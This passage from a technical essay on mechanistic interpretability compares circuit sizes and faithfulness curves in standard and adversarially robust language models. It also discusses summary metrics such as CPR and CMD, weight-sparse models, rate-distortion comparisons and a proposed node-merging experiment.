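The scores at each size show where the curves cross.

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model needs fewer of its strongest edges than the robust model to recover most of the behaviour, but its score barely changes between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. A plausible explanation is that the rest of its behaviour depends on thousands of weak edges, while more of the robust model's behaviour depends on its top 2,000.

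Elimadi also reports the area under each curve, which favours the standard model by 0.87 to 0.60. The size axis is logarithmic, so circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges take up two thirds of it. The standard model leads by about 0.40 in that range and trails by about 0.14 in the rest. The difference in area therefore mostly reflects edge sets that Elimadi considers too unfaithful to count as circuits. Many of them have negative scores, meaning that they do worse than the fully corrupted run. The largest possible area is about 10.4, so both models' average scores on this axis are below 0.1.

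Each tested size above 512 is roughly double the last, so a crossing recorded at 1,000 could be anywhere from 513 to 1,000, and two models with the same recorded crossing could differ by almost a factor of two. At 95%, the standard model crosses somewhere above 8,000 and the robust model somewhere above 1,000, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 16. These ranges assume that neither curve rises above the target and falls back between tested sizes.

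That assumption is doubtful, because the robust model's score falls from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% at every larger tested size, the robust model needs 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The fourfold gap at 90% is also sensitive to small changes in score. The standard model scored 0.89 at 2,000 edges, so a rise of about 0.01 there would have halved the number of edges it needed. A fall of about 0.02 in the robust model's score at 1,000 edges would have doubled the number that model needed.

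Elimadi found the same pattern in other models. Four robust models, trained with different attack settings, passed the checks for a fair comparison. All four needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to score 90% and 2,000 to score 95%. In a new pair trained on a different body of text, the standard model needed 8,000 edges to score 95% and the robust one needed 2,000. These results are fairly convincing about the direction of the difference, but they are not fully independent. The four robust models were all compared with the same standard model, and Elimadi did not resample the prompts or repeat the standard training with another seed.

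On a second task, completing years, the standard model needed 8,000 edges for 95% and the robust model needed 2,000. But the robust model was worse at the task, scoring 0.44 against the standard model's 0.67, so Elimadi does not count this result as evidence for the main claim.

The search method could also affect the curves more than the training does. Choosing edges so that they stayed connected raised the area under an EAP-IG curve on the naming task by 0.81, three times the gap between the two models. Elimadi used this method to check the choice of search algorithm, but the crossings in the table come from plain ranking.

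### Reducing a curve to a few numbers

A threshold crossing has a clear meaning but uses only one part of the curve. An area uses all of it, but the axis determines which part counts most. Mueller and colleagues proposed two areas for *MIB*, both with the proportion of edges on an ordinary linear axis. With $f(C_k)$ as the faithfulness score of a circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges, they are

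$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do well on the task, even if they do better than the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, penalizes any departure from the full model in either direction, so it is closer to a measure of fidelity. If no circuit scores above 1, CMD is 1 minus CPR.

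Applied to Elimadi's scores, both measures reverse the verdict of the logarithmic area.

| Summary | Standard model | Robust model | Share of the axis below 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, logarithmic axis | 0.87 | 0.60 | 66% |
| CPR | 0.94 | 0.96 | 3% |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3% |

On the linear axis, half the area comes from circuits that keep more than half of the model, which nobody would try to read. Merging curves have the same problem. For a circuit of 512 components, descriptions with more than 256 groups would take up half of a linear axis but only one ninth of a logarithmic one. An area is more useful if it covers only the sizes someone might use, such as 4 to 64 groups. Mueller and colleagues designed their measures to compare search methods within a model. Across models, a better CMD could mean a simpler mechanism or just an easier search.

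A ratio of sizes at equal performance is easier to interpret, especially if it holds along the whole curve. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero, and compared one with an ordinary model that predicts Python code equally well. They pruned both to a range of target losses on simple coding tasks. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Some of that gap may come from how they count edges. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, and an ordinary model has nonzero weights almost everywhere, so each node added to its circuit adds many edges.

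In a few cases they also merged nodes that looked redundant into one rescaled node, and they warn that this can hide a node's other functions. They did not track how fidelity changed as they merged nodes.

In research on vision, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, summarized whole curves by their shape. They compared people with 18 neural networks at sorting distorted images into 16 categories. From each system's pattern of mistakes they inferred a rate–distortion curve, then computed three numbers:

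- The slope is the amount of extra information needed for a given gain in fidelity.
- The curvature measures how abruptly that cost changes.
- The area summarizes efficiency over the whole curve.

Most of the networks had steeper and more sharply curved trade-offs than people. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, was about as accurate as people but still had a higher slope and curvature. Across all the systems, differences between families of networks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Equally accurate systems can therefore have different curves, which is a good reason to compare the curves' shapes as well as a single crossing point.

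These summaries would be harder to use on merged circuits, because a merging curve has a handful of noisy points, whereas Caglar and colleagues compute smooth theoretical curves from behaviour. Curvature is especially sensitive to noise, and it depends on the units of the axes, as a visible bend does. Slope is safer if the researcher states it in plain terms, such as the fidelity lost each time the number of groups halves.

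### A version with merging

Elimadi's pair of models would suit a test of merging, because the two have the same architecture and therefore the same heads and neurons. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train several standard and several robust models from the same checkpoint, with the text in a different order each time.
2. Find a circuit of heads and neurons in each model. Start every merging run from the combined list, so that all the models begin with the same components.
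3. Use the same prompts for every model, and base the main result on those that all the models answer correctly.
4. Fix the numbers of groups in advance, with each about 1.4 times the last. Run the single-model sweep described earlier on every model with the same algorithm and seeds, using KL divergence as the measure.
5. Draw a new sample of test prompts with replacement, using the same sample for each pair of models. Recompute both curves, both crossings and their ratio. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

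KL divergence needs a common scale across models, because robust training may make a model less confident, which limits how much the divergence can grow. One option is to divide by the divergence from holding all components at their average values. An error of 0.1 nats would then count as 20% if that maximum divergence is 0.5 nats, but as 50% if it is 0.2. The raw values should appear alongside the scaled ones.

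Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise because some prompts are hard for both. If each model's average fidelity has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, compared with 0.028 if each model had separate prompts.

The intervals for crossings could still be wide, because a small uncertainty in fidelity becomes a much larger uncertainty in size where the curve is flat. Elimadi's standard model gains only 0.04 over the three doublings from 1,000 to 8,000 edges. On a stretch like that, a score error of 0.02 moves the crossing by one and a half doublings, or a factor of almost three. If a curve never reaches the target in some samples, the researcher should record the crossing as beyond the grid instead of dropping those samples. Resampling prompts doesn't capture differences between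 training runs, so the result also needs to hold across the separately trained pairs.

The pruning result doesn't predict how this experiment would turn out. If the standard model's thousands of weak edges come from components that do much the same job, pruning has to keep nearly all of the edges, but merging could put the components in one group. The standard model might then need no more groups than the robust one. If the weak edges do many different things, merging would fail on them too, and the robust model would keep its advantage.

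### Different sizes and newer models

Several studies compare pruned circuits across model sizes, though usually at one level of faithfulness. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of performance in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models tended to have circuits with more nodes, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 on four tasks. That range contains at most six model sizes, so a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence. The node counts also don't adjust for larger models usually having more heads. Circuit size sometimes fluctuated considerably during training, so comparing a single checkpoint per model could mislead. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required.

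Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that widening their sparse models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the models more capable and their circuits smaller. Model size alone therefore does not determine circuit size.

Models with different numbers of components may still work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test for this without comparing circuit sizes. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether the internal representations of one model's variants are closer to that model than to the other. A score near 1 means the representations don't distinguish the two models. The models came from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. On the naming task, the average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92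 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If a large and a small Pythia model share a method, a good merging algorithm should bring them to a similar number of groups, even though the larger one starts with more components.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* looks for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness score of at least 85% in three newer models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, with GPT-2 Small as a baseline. Mueller and colleagues use ten circuit sizes per model, but their largest model has 8 billion parameters. All of these studies prune components rather than merge them, so merging curves are still missing for language models of every size.
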